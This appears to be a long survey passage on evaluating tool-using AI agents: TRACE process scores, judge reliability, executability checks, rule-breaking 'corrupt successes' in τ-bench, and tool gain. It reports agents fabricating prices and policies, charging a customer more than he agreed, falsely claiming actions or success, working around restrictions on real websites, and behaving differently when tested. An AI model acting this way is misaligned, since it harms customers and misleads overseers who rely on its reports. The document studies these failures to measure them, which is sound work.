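e_t = (a_t, i_t, o_t)  and  E_t = {e_1, e_2, …, e_t}

TRACE records what the tools returned in a bank that leaves out the model's thoughts, so an LLM judge can compare the model's thought at each step with the bank. TRACE calculates three scores from the bank.

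Efficiency is the share of the collected evidence that the answer needed. After a run that ends correctly, the judge picks out the smallest set of evidence, E_min, from which the answer follows:

efficiency = |E_min| / |E_n|

Here E_n is all the evidence in the bank at the end of the run.

Hallucination is the share of steps with an ungrounded thought. The judge compares each thought with the evidence from earlier steps. H(s_t) is 1 if the thought states a specific fact that the evidence does not support, and 0 otherwise. Plans and reasonable inferences do not count against the model. For a run of n steps:

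hallucination = (H(s_1) + H(s_2) + … + H(s_n)) / n

Adaptivity covers what happens after a tool fails. A step scores 1 if the model recognises the failure and tries a sensible alternative, and 0 if it gives up or keeps repeating the failed call.

Applied as written, the first two formulas give these scores for the four Harwick Bridge runs:

| Run | Efficiency | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| A: one search, correct year | 1/1 = 1 | 0 |
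| B: answer from memory | 0/0, undefined | 1/1 = 1 |
| C: seven searches, first one sufficient | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 | 0 |
| D: two failed searches, false report | 0/2 = 0 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |

Run D has a TRACE efficiency score of 0 because neither error message helped to establish the year, but its quality per call under TIDE-Bench would be 0.5.

The efficiency score measures waste only among the calls made in the run, a limit that Kim and colleagues acknowledge. If one call could fetch a yearly total but the model instead fetches twelve monthly figures and adds them, all twelve calls are necessary to its answer and the run scores 1. Finding the shortest possible sequence of calls would mean searching through every combination of tools.

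The judge's instructions are also more lenient than the formula. Under them, the judge assesses each piece of evidence without hindsight and rejects only what is completely irrelevant. The last six searches in Run C all concerned the bridge, so a judge that followed the instructions closely might accept all six and give the run a score near 1 instead of 0.14.

### Testing the judge on planted flaws

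To test whether the scores can be trusted, Kim and colleagues built a set of trajectories with known faults. They started from GTA, a benchmark of questions about images and other files with one correct trajectory per question. GPT-4o listed other valid orders for the same calls, then rewrote some runs to include a wasteful call, a misread tool result or a failed call followed by a recovery. In one of the examples GPT-4o worked from, the tool reads the brand on a beer bottle as Magna, but the model calls it Heineken in its next thought.

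The dataset contains the 761 trajectories that three language models all accepted as valid examples. Of these, 168 have no flaw, 171 contain waste, 251 contain a hallucination and 171 contain a tool failure. A person checked a random sample and agreed with the labels in 98.8% of cases.

Five models then acted as judges, both with TRACE and as plain judges that read the whole trajectory without an evidence bank. The table gives the percentage of steps that each judged correctly, averaged over runs.

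| Judge | Efficiency, plain | Efficiency, TRACE | Hallucination, plain | Hallucination, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1 | 94.6 | 89.7 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| o3-mini | 90.2 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.7 | 70.5 | 89.6 | 93.8 |

The evidence bank clearly helped the judges find waste. For hallucination, it made little difference to GPT-4.1 and none to o3-mini, and for adaptivity, only the smallest judge improved much. On a second set, made from the m&m's benchmark, the gain in efficiency judgements was under two points for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, and Claude did slightly worse with TRACE.

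Most steps in these runs have no flaw, which makes high percentages easier to reach. Suppose each run has four steps and each run with a hallucination has one bad step. A judge that never reported a hallucination would then be right on every step of 510 runs and on three of the four steps in each of the other 251, an average of about 92%. Requiring a unanimous vote for inclusion probably also removed many ambiguous cases that a judge would meet in real runs.

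Kim and colleagues also compared TRACE with PIPA, an earlier protocol whose judge prompt appears in *AURA* (2025). For PIPA's state consistency score, a judge decides whether each thought or call fits the user's request and the steps before it. Correct and efficient runs that differ only in the order of their calls should all score 100. On such runs, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, TRACE averaged 98.7 with a standard deviation of 1.3, and PIPA averaged 77.3 with a standard deviation of 10.0. PIPA's scores fell when an agent handled several input files in parallel, since a step about the second file may have little connection with the step before it.

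Over all the trajectories, the gap was narrower for some judges, such as Llama-3.3-70B (90.0 against 88.1). The comparison gives TRACE an advantage because PIPA's prompt covers consistency and accuracy but doesn't directly mention unnecessary calls. The comparison is good evidence that TRACE tolerates different valid orders, but weaker evidence that it is better overall.

### Agents with similar accuracy

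Kim and colleagues used TRACE to score nine agents on GTA. Accuracy on GTA combines right-or-wrong marks on multiple-choice questions with similarity scores for longer answers and images. The TRACE scores are averages over four judges, and a higher hallucination score means fewer hallucinations.

| Agent | Accuracy | Efficiency | Efficiency, lowest and highest judge | Hallucination score | Adaptivity |
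|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.528 | 0.933 | 0.896–0.966 | 0.978 | 0.81 |
| o3-mini | 0.526 | 0.938 | 0.891–0.989 | 0.994 | 0.63 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.520 | 0.944 | 0.925–0.969 | 0.951 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.390 | 0.903 | 0.865–0.945 | 0.912 | 0.87 |
| Llama-70B | 0.374 | 0.778 | 0.706–0.878 | 0.912 | 0.88 |

They conclude that Qwen-72B is more efficient than GPT-4.1, though the evidence is weak. The two models' scores differ by 0.01, but the judges' scores for GPT-4.1 alone range from 0.90 to 0.97. Claude and o3-mini rate Qwen-72B as more efficient, while GPT-4.1 and Llama rate GPT-4.1 higher, so a developer who used only one judge could get either ranking.

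The difference in adaptivity is larger, and all four judges put o3-mini below both GPT-4.1 and Qwen-72B. The team created failures by adding fake tools with names close to real ones, such as FastOCR beside OCR. These tools always returned a message that they were unavailable, so an agent that seldom picks them has few failures to recover from. The judges' scores for o3-mini are all multiples of 1/22, so they probably come from only 22 failures. With 22 failures, a score of 0.63 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.4 to 0.8.

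Llama-70B and Qwen-7B are a clearer example. Their accuracies are within 0.02 of each other, but all four judges rate Qwen-7B as more efficient, three by at least 0.13 and Claude by only 0.01. Efficiency is scored only on correct runs, however, so the two models are compared on somewhat different questions. The paper also describes them as differing significantly in adaptivity, but their scores are 0.88 and 0.87.

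Process scores can mislead as badly as accuracy when read alone. Mistral-7B had a nearly perfect hallucination score of 0.999 but an accuracy of 0.015. It avoided unsupported claims mostly by stopping when it could not continue.

### Is an answer from memory a hallucination?

Kim and colleagues count a thought as a hallucination if it relies on a fact that is not in the evidence bank, even a true fact from the model's own knowledge. This is why Run B, which gave the correct year from memory, has the worst possible score in the table of runs.

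There are good reasons for the rule. A run that never searched doesn't show whether a system can use a search tool. The model's memory may also be out of date, and a user cannot check it. The rule suits GTA particularly well because the agents have to read images through tools. If no tool has examined a bottle, a claim about its brand is almost certainly a guess, even if it is right.

The rule works less well for general knowledge. Most people use "hallucination" for a false or invented statement, and 1931 is neither. Penalising every remembered fact would also encourage tool overuse, in which a model searches for things it already knows, and would penalise models for correcting faulty tool results. Yang and colleagues found reasoning in which models questioned a corrupted tool result and even stated the correct answer. TRACE's definition would count that answer as a hallucination.

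*ParaAgent* (2026), by contrast, checks faithfulness only for claims that the answer presents as coming from tools, so an answer with no such claims passes. Run B would pass if the model gave the year without attributing it to a tool, and Run D would fail because the model wrote that it had found the year.

ParaAgent's rule seems to protect users better. TRACE gives Run D a hallucination score of 0.33, better than Run B's 1, because Run D's two reasonable search steps dilute its false report. Yet Run D is the one that deceives the user. Under ParaAgent's rule, however, a system could pass by never citing a tool, so an evaluator would need to measure separately whether it made the calls it needed. The planted hallucinations cannot show which rule is better, because they are all misread tool results and none is a correct answer from memory.

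### Whether every call could run

Wrong arguments and failed execution are easier to check mechanically. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed program, with no LLM judge, to check each call against the rules of the test environment. A call is executable if the tool exists, its arguments have the right form, any values it refers to are available, its preconditions hold and the environment accepts it. A prefix, meaning the first k calls of a run, is executable if all k calls are. The program needs no reference trajectory because it accepts any sequence that meets these conditions.

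Three of their measures are most relevant here. First-error depth is the position of the first invalid call. The trajectory executability rate is the share of runs with no invalid call. The recovery rate is, among runs with an invalid call, the share that still succeed. When a call fails, the program also records one of five causes: a badly formed request, a missing or outdated reference, an unmet precondition, a conflict with the current state or missing information.

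In one of their examples, an agent has to delete a contact. It first gives the contact's phone number where the tool expects an identifier, and the environment rejects the call. The agent then looks up the identifier and deletes the contact. The task succeeds, but the first-error depth is 1 and the run does not count as fully executable.

The team ran 564 tasks from three benchmarks with three models and four methods, 6,768 runs in all. These are the results for GPT-5.4 on 200 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of multi-step tool calling:

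| Method | Runs with no invalid call | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Model acts without a separate plan | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Model writes a plan but need not follow it | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Model acts on its plan | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| A checker approves the plan before the model acts on it | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The last two methods have the same success rate, but acting on an unchecked plan led to an invalid call in more than half the runs. The effect was stronger with Llama-4 Maverick. When it acted on an unchecked plan, only 10 of 200 runs had no invalid call, and all 10 succeeded. Another 138 succeeded after at least one invalid call, so 93% of the 148 successes involved a recovery. Overall success is the sum of the two groups:

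0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.726 ≈ 0.74

Whether an invalid call matters depends on the task. A rejected look-up causes a short delay, and it can be reasonable to try a call to learn how a tool behaves. Invalid calls are more worrying in a workflow that makes payments or changes records, where a failure halfway through may leave the job partly done. First-error depth does not distinguish harmless rejections from harmful ones.

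Checking plans brought no consistent gain on 164 airline and retail tasks from τ³-bench, a successor to τ-bench. With GPT-5.4, runs with and without the check were equally likely to be free of invalid calls (0.93), and runs without it succeeded slightly more often (0.51 against 0.46). Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a plan made in advance can become outdated as the customer replies, though they did not test this explanation.

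A tool call can run without error and still be wrong, as with a mistaken search for "Harwick Tunnel" or a request that opens another customer's record. Rezaeian and colleagues warn that a fully executable run may be unsafe or violate someone's privacy, so evaluators need to check separately whether the agent's actions were allowed.

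## Correct results reached by breaking the rules

A trajectory is technically correct if the agent used the right tools, with the right arguments, in an order that works. It is procedurally proper if the agent also followed its rules and told the user truthfully what happened. A trajectory that reaches the correct end state but breaks a rule or misinforms the user is a corrupt success.

Customer service is a good place to find corrupt successes because companies write their rules down. In *τ-bench*, the agent works for an online shop or an airline. The shop lets a customer cancel or modify a pending order only once, while the airline has more complex rules about payment methods, checked bags and flight changes. The agent's instructions include the rules, and a program grades the agent by comparing the final database with a target. Rabanser and colleagues like this design because the grade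 doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Breaking a τ-bench rule causes an agent to score zero only if the breach changes the database. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) states more broadly that an agent that breaks any rule scores zero, even if it does what the customer asked.

### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, March 2026) proposes Procedure-Aware Evaluation to find corrupt successes, where a model reaches the correct result by breaking the rules.

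The method sorts an agent's actions into read actions, which retrieve information such as a booking, write actions, which change a record, and communicate actions, which send the user a message. The evaluator also keeps the rules, the tool results and the conversation, and uses them to run four consistency checks. Two further checks assess how well the agent served the customer. The examples come from runs that τ-bench marked as successes.

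| Check | What the evaluator compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Actions with the rules | Kimi paid a refund to a gift card after the customer had confirmed a different payment method |
| Policy faithfulness | Statements about the rules with the rules | Kimi told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that does not exist |
| Execution consistency | Claims about actions with the actions taken | An agent agrees to transfer a customer to a person and never makes the call |
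| Data faithfulness | Facts in messages with the tool results | Kimi gave 5 PM as the departure time of an 11 PM flight |
| Intent adherence | Actions with the user's stated wishes | GPT-5 tried to transfer a customer who had refused a transfer |
| Question fulfilment | Replies with the user's questions | GPT-5 transferred a customer without answering a pending question |

Each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The score of a run is a product:

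U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

U is 1 if the benchmark marks the run a success and 0 otherwise. The other six factors are the checks, in the order of the table, so failing any one of them sets the score to zero.

### A run that charged three times the agreed price

In one run that Cao and colleagues publish, a simulated customer, Omar Rossi, asks the model Mistral-Large-3 to change a Newark-to-Chicago flight. He wants to move from basic economy to economy, put the ticket in his own name and add three checked bags.

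Mistral looks up Rossi's profile and his four reservations and finds the right one, which shows a payment of $161. When Rossi asks for the upgrade, Mistral does not look up any economy fares. It tells him he paid $131, the new price is an estimated $200 and the difference is $69. Rossi agrees to pay the $69 with his gift card, and Mistral makes the write call. The system returns two new fares, $155 and $185, totaling $340, and takes $209 from the card. Mistral then adds the bags free of charge and changes the passenger, after Rossi agrees to each change.

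The database now matches the target, so the run earns full marks. The benchmark's communication check passes automatically because the task lists nothing that the agent must tell the customer.

Under Procedure-Aware Evaluation, the run fails three checks. It fails policy compliance because the airline's rules require the customer to confirm a charge first, and Rossi confirmed $69. It fails data faithfulness because no tool had returned a price of $200, and intent adherence because Rossi had agreed to a specific amount. The other three checks pass:

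U′ = 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 × 0 × 0 × 1 = 0

Two points in the published account look wrong. Cao and colleagues call the $131 a fabrication, but the $209 that the system charged implies the same figure, since 340 − 209 = 131. The $161 may include a $30 extra such as insurance. They also write that Rossi left believing he had paid $69, although Mistral's message to him after the charge gave the cost of the upgrade as $209 and the balance left on his card as $71. The run still fails, because Rossi learned the real price only after he had paid it.

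### How many successes were corrupt

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on 114 retail and 50 airline tasks. Each model attempted each task four times, for a total of 1,968 runs. GPT-4.1 simulated the customer. GPT-5 also served as the judge. It read the rules, the expected outcome and the whole transcript, then marked the checks and identified the turn where each fault occurred.

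| Model | Retail: success | Retail: success with all checks passed | Airline: success | Airline: success with all checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

The share of successes that are corrupt is the drop in success rate divided by the original rate. For GPT-5 in retail, it is 0.21/0.79, or 27%. The highest share is 78%, for Mistral in the airline tasks. Mistral beats Kimi in retail on success alone, but Kimi leads once all six checks count. The airline ranking stays the same.

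The checks also reduce consistency. GPT-5's pass^4 in retail, the chance that all four attempts succeed, falls from 0.58 to 0.24, and no model scores higher with the checks in either domain. All three models are older than today's leading models, so these rates may not hold for newer systems.

The models tend to fail in different ways. In the airline successes, GPT-5's most common fault was breaking a rule (13 of 37 faults), Kimi's was misstating a rule (22 of 46) and Mistral's was misreporting data (27 of 95). Software that blocks forbidden calls would probably help GPT-5 more than Kimi, since it would not stop Kimi from misstating the rules.

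### False alarms and missed violations

Six checks give a judge six chances to fail a clean run by mistake. Suppose that each check wrongly fails 5% of clean runs and that these errors are independent. The share of clean runs that fail at least one check is then

1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 0.26

GPT-5's rate of corrupt success is 27%. A judge that is right 95% of the time on each check could have produced almost all of that figure by flagging runs that had nothing wrong with them.

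The manual review makes it unlikely that chance errors by the judge produced most of the flags. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed the flags on 30 of 32 for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for Kimi and 60 of 63 for Mistral, or 94–95% for each model. GPT-5 had about 120 airline successes. If the judge missed nothing, about 90 of them were clean and it wrongly flagged two of those, a false-flag rate of less than 0.4% per check.

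But the reviewers read only the runs the judge had flagged, so nobody measured how many violations it missed. The true share of corrupt successes could therefore be higher than the published one. This matters most for GPT-5, which judged its own runs, because any leniency toward them would show up as missed violations. The reviewers also started from the judge's explanation, and it is easier to agree with an explanation than to find a fault unaided.

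The review did not cover retail, where Kimi and Mistral change places. The evidence there is thinner, mainly a check in which Cao and colleagues confirmed 89% of 150 randomly chosen judgements. Still, the reversal would hold even if the judge were fairly inaccurate. If the same share of both models' flags were false, Mistral would regain its lead only if that share exceeded 61%. Missed violations could also restore the old order, but the judge would have to have missed violations in about two-fifths of Kimi's clean successes and in none of Mistral's.

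### Faults in the benchmark

Some runs expose mistakes in the test itself. In one, a simulated customer with a family emergency asks GPT-5 to cancel a basic economy ticket. GPT-5 correctly refuses to cancel it, change its date or add insurance, then offers a new booking. The customer accepts in the same message as the marker that ends the conversation, so GPT-5 never gets the chance to book.

The run earned full marks only because of this accident. A new booking would have met the task's written conditions, which forbid cancelling or changing the old reservation. But it would have scored zero, because the task also requires the database to stay unchanged.

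The marker also probably inflates Mistral's total for execution faults. In two of the three Mistral runs that Cao and colleagues print in full, the customer's final confirmation ends the conversation in the same way, yet they count the missing action against Mistral. Both runs would still be corrupt without that fault, because they have other violations.

Cao (2026) later audited the rules themselves in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, using the same three models and τ²-bench, the second version of the benchmark. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depend on ambiguous rules. For example, the rules forbid flight changes on a basic economy ticket but let any customer change cabin. They do not settle whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. The answer key accepts this route in one task and rejects it in another. GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of its attempts at the seven tasks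 and 64.5% of its attempts at the others.

Ambiguous rules also cause problems for the compliance check, since a judge who reads a rule one way will flag an agent that follows the other reading. Cao found no retail tasks of this kind, partly because the shop's tools reject many forbidden changes. This problem is therefore less likely to affect the retail reversal than the airline results.

In one of the seven tasks, the answer key requires a change that the airline's rules forbid. The customer wants to fly to JFK instead of LaGuardia, but the airline does not allow a change of destination. Kimi and Mistral made the change anyway and succeeded in five of their eight attempts. GPT-5 declined to change the reservation in three of its four attempts, booked a separate trip instead and scored zero every time. The corrupt successes on this task are the fault of the answer key.

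*PolicyBank* (2026) draws on audits that found other τ-bench answer keys in conflict with the written rules. The developers of τ³-bench have since revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao identified, but they left the text of the rules as it was. Many rules also go untested. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), two LLM judges estimated that the τ³-bench airline tasks challenge only 31% to 46% of the airline's rules, so an agent that passes every task may never have had a reason to break the rest.

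### Whether every violation should count the same

The product formula gives the same zero to a run with one small slip and a run with five serious faults. Cao and colleagues flagged a Kimi run for telling a customer that basic economy tickets cannot be modified without mentioning that the customer could change cabin. The answer was only incomplete, but the run gets the same zero as one that charged Omar Rossi $209. Cao and colleagues accept this criticism and suggest weighting violations by the risk they pose.

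A strict gate makes sense when the rule matters. If the evaluator averaged the checks instead, a clear answer to one question could partly make up for an unauthorised charge, which few companies would accept. But when the list includes minor rules, almost every correct result counts as corrupt under a strict gate.

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe software that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check its runs against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule in 48 (83%) of the 58 τ²-bench runs in which it earned full marks. The most frequent breach was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which often makes no difference to the result. Agents also skipped a compulsory calculator for sums such as 248 + 259. Sharma and colleagues ask whether developers mean such rules as orders or as advice,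 which the instructions often do not make clear.

A narrower definition of rule-breaking gives much lower rates. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) used a program that checks only the calls that change records, and only against the written rules. By that test, 95–99% of successful airline runs on τ²-bench broke no rules, although another model broke a rule in 17 of its 98 successes. These runs come from different models than those Cao and colleagues tested, so the definition probably explains only part of the gap with their 27–78%.

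How an evaluator reads a single rule can greatly change the measured rate of violations. The airline's agent must get the customer's confirmation before it changes a record. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured the share of one model's record-changing calls that broke the airline's rules, across failed and successful runs. The share was 66.3% if every change needs its own confirmation and 36.8% if one confirmation can cover several. A rate of corrupt success is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also publishes the rules and how they read them.

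Weighting faults by severity would probably not put Mistral back ahead of Kimi if their retail faults resemble their airline faults. On the airline tasks, Mistral's faults included more invented prices and flight details, while many of Kimi's were loose statements about the rules. Nobody has rescored the runs to check this.

Rates of rule-breaking also differ between benchmarks. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), annotators found at least one violation in 123 of 164 τ³-bench runs by one small model and 151 of 163 by another. These counts include failed runs as well as successful ones. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of business software tasks, some tasks had explicit prohibitions, and models broke none of the prohibitions in 91.2% of 2,640 attempts at those tasks. Most failures on those tasks were due to unfinished work, since 644 of the 876 failed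 attempts broke no prohibition.

### Rule-breaking outside the simulations

According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude took unintended actions on real websites and mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

Such incidents show that the problem occurs but not how often, and a rate measured in simulation may not carry over to ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. If the same is true of customer service, the rates from τ-bench overstate how often deployed agents break rules.

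*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely overstated their success in about 2% of 8,600 real programming sessions. That is far below 27%, but it covers only severe cases of one kind of fault. It would not include an agent that misstates a refund rule or charges more than the customer agreed to.

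## How much access to tools improves answers

Developers give models tools because they expect better answers. Tool gain measures how far they get them. It is a model's accuracy with tools available minus the same model's accuracy without them, on the same questions:

tool gain = accuracy with tools − accuracy without tools

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without tools and 69 with them, its tool gain is +0.09, or nine percentage points. The calculation includes every question, even those on which the model had tools but called none. *PRIOR* (2026), a study of how training affects tool use, computes the gain this way over 6,431 questions.

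The gain from tool access is a net figure. Nine extra correct answers could mean that tools corrected nine wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, or that they corrected 30 and spoiled 21. A developer would probably examine the second system much more closely before releasing it.

### What has to stay the same

The difference in score between runs with and without tools shows the effect of tools only if nothing else changes. Both runs need the same model, questions, token limit and scorer, and their prompts should differ only in the description of the tools. A model that runs out of tokens before it answers scores zero, however well it was reasoning, and changing the scorer alone can move a score about as much as the largest tool gain in TIDE-Bench.

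The same model may also answer differently by chance on a second attempt, so *R²* (2026), which looks for redundant tool use in questions about images, runs every question five times with tools and five times without. It counts a question as benefiting from tools only if the model is right at least four times with them and at most twice without them, and calls a tool in at least three of the five runs with tools.

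### TIDE-Bench with and without tools

Li and colleagues ran eight systems with and without tools on six sets of 500 questions. The table shows the gains on the three factual sets and the average number of tool calls per question across all six sets.

| System | SimpleQA | HotpotQA | SQuAD v2 | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.352 | +0.102 | −0.054 | 0.385 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.126 | +0.016 | −0.062 | 0.222 |
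| Qwen3-32B | +0.392 | +0.032 | −0.084 | 0.537 |
| GPT-4o | +0.308 | +0.046 | −0.080 | 1.029 |
| GPT-5 | +0.096 | −0.064 | +0.024 | 0.312 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.058 | −0.092 | +0.014 | 0.012 |
| Search-R1 | +0.628 | +0.232 | −0.326 | 2.112 |
| Tool-Star | +0.226 | +0.056 | −0.022 | 1.154 |
| Average | +0.259 | +0.041 | −0.074 | 0.720 |

In mathematics the average gains were −0.033 on GSM8K, −0.024 on MATH and −0.006 on Omni-MATH.

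Li and colleagues' explanation for the pattern is that a tool helps only when it addresses what makes the task hard. A SimpleQA question usually depends on one fact, so a single good search can answer it. In HotpotQA the model still has to select and combine several facts after the search. Code helps in mathematics only if the model can turn the problem into the right program. On SQuAD v2, extra passages may lead a model to answer a question that has no answer.

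This is plausible, but the team did not test it, for example by giving the models the right passages and checking whether accuracy rose. Some of the averages also depend heavily on Search-R1. Its developers trained it to search, so it does badly when it cannot (0.080 on SimpleQA). Without it, the average gains are +0.206 on SimpleQA, +0.014 on HotpotQA and −0.038 on SQuAD v2, so only the SimpleQA result still looks like a clear benefit. In mathematics, some systems had almost no room to improve. GPT-5 scored 0.984 on MATH without tools, missing only eight questions.

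### Answers lost without a call

GPT-5.4 is the strangest case in the table because it lost correct answers when tools were available, though it made only about 36 calls over 3,000 questions. It got 46 fewer answers right on HotpotQA and 29 fewer on SimpleQA, a net loss of 75. Even if all 36 calls fell on these two sets and each turned a right answer into a wrong one, that would leave a net loss of about 39 answers on questions where GPT-5.4 called no tool. It also lost 42 answers on Omni-MATH.

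Chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Even if 200 of the 500 HotpotQA answers had flipped at random between the two runs, the net change would typically be about 14 answers. A quirk of the LLM judge is also unlikely to explain it, because F1 fell too, from 0.437 to 0.377 on SimpleQA and from 0.383 to 0.350 on HotpotQA.

The prompt and the token limit also changed between the runs. The prompt with tools had to explain the tools and the markers for calling them, and the limit rose from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. A higher limit should help if it has any effect, so the prompt is more likely to have caused the loss.

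Li and colleagues' comparison measures the combined effect of tools, a different prompt and a higher token limit, although they write that it isolates the effect of allowing tool calls. The differences in prompt and limit affect the gains as well as the losses. Qwen3-4B's runs with tools averaged about 3,960 tokens, including the prompt and the search results, so the lower limit on runs without tools may have cut some of them off and inflated the model's gain.

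### Offering a tool and using it

A model can change its answer because it called a tool, or merely because the prompt offered one. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separate the two by sorting the questions whose result changed. Here is an invented breakdown of the move from 60 to 69 correct answers:

| Change when tools are available | Model called a tool | Model called nothing |
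|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer becomes right | 15 | 3 |
| Right answer becomes wrong | 5 | 4 |

The gain is (15 + 3 − 5 − 4)/100 = +0.09, with +0.10 from the runs with calls and −0.01 from the runs without. Ma and colleagues applied this breakdown to two models that were learning to crop and zoom into images. Most of the improvement during training also appeared when the models had no tools. Training reduced the harm that tools did, but the models made only limited progress on questions they failed without tools.

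Merely offering a model a tool can greatly reduce its accuracy. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 easy questions in ten subjects and asked them with and without offering a related tool that could not supply the answer. For example, they asked which planet is closest to the Sun while offering a look-up tool for astronomical data. Across six models, accuracy fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% when it was offered. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of its runs. On one question, it correctly named an anemometer without a tool, but when offered a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information.

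GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost unaffected, so the problem depends on the model. Adding an instruction that tools are optional and do not limit what the model may answer raised Flash-Lite to 64.4% and Llama 3.3 70B from 38.0% to 83.6%. However, the instruction also made GPT-OSS 20B call the tool less often on questions that needed it (72.4% of runs, down from 94.4%).

These questions are a deliberately hard case because the tool provided was never useful. TIDE-Bench provides a search tool that often is, and Paturi and colleagues did not test GPT-5.4. Their result makes it more plausible that a prompt could make GPT-5.4 answer fewer questions correctly, but does not show that it did.

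Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, added two steps between the runs with and without tools. In the first, the model had to follow the prompt format for tool calls but had no tools. In the second, it could make calls, but they returned an empty placeholder. These are the accuracies of GPT-4.1-mini, in per cent, averaged over original questions and versions with distracting text:

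| Condition | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text, no tools | 90.7 | 87.1 |
| Tool-call format, no tools | 86.8 | 85.7 |
| Tools that return a placeholder | 48.8 | 84.9 |
| Working tools | 76.6 | 86.4 |

On GSM8K the only tool was a calculator. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the calling procedure lowered accuracy by about 38 points and that the calculator's results restored about 28. Both estimates are probably too high, because a model that calls the calculator and receives a placeholder may do worse than one that never calls it. The overall loss of 14 points does not depend on the placeholder condition. It also does not depend on the distracting text, since accuracy on the original questions was 93.2% without tools and 75.4% with them.

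### What filtering does to the gain

Tools can raise a model's score only on questions it fails without them, and lower it only on questions it answers correctly without them. Removing the easy questions therefore changes the gain even if the tool and the model stay the same. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly without tools. With a search tool, it corrects 40% of its 300 wrong answers, which adds 120 correct answers, but gets 5% of the other 700 questions wrong, which removes 35. The gain in accuracy is 85/1,000, or +0.085. If the evaluator keeps only the 300 questions the model failed without tools, the gain is 120/300, or +0.40.

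Both figures are right. The first estimates how much the tool would help someone who asks ordinary questions, and the second estimates how much it helps on questions that are hard for this model.

Li and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as the filter. SimpleQA and MATH already had 500 questions each, so the filter removed nothing from them, and the large SimpleQA gain does not come from filtering. The HotpotQA gain was measured on questions that a small model found hard, but a larger model may still find many of them easy. GPT-5 answered 56.6% of them correctly without tools, so using tools could also have turned many correct answers into wrong ones.

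The filter probably made search look worse than it is on SQuAD v2. It kept only questions on which Qwen3-4B's answer shared no words with the reference, and these likely include many that the model had correctly called unanswerable. Search can add little on such questions, so the loss of 0.074 may be a poor guide to its effect on ordinary reading questions.

Filters also go out of date. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a set of questions meant to require scientific software. GPT-5.4 without tools solved 127 of the 478 candidates, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 95 of the remaining 351, and GPT-5.5 solved 121 of the remaining 256. That left 135 questions, and a stronger model might remove more. A large gain from tools on any earlier version would have depended partly on which model had done the filtering.

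The choice of filter can also be unfair to particular models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that no model rose in the ranking when its own pretrained base had done the filtering. Similarly, Justin Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that when a benchmark keeps the questions few models solve, a model that takes part in the filtering cannot benefit from its own vote if the evaluator scores the same answers used for filtering. Li and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B again after filtering, so the proof does not strictly apply, but the model's accuracy without tools may still be somewhat too low and its tool gain somewhat too high, compared with those of GPT-4o or GPT-5.

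### Whether the tools made the difference

A positive gain does not show which answers the tools made possible. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, looked for those answers in two agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which answer questions about images and can write code to crop, enlarge or measure them. In one run, an agent was asked what a glove in a street-food photograph was made of. It wrote code that only displayed the photograph again, and then answered. A model without tools answered correctly on its first attempt.

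The team compared each agent with two alternatives on 15 benchmarks covering photographs, text in images, charts and mathematics. One was the same agent with a prompt that forbade code. The other was a model the team trained on data from the same source as DeepEyesV2's, with the tool calls removed. For 93.2% of the questions that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, at least one of these alternatives also found the answer. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

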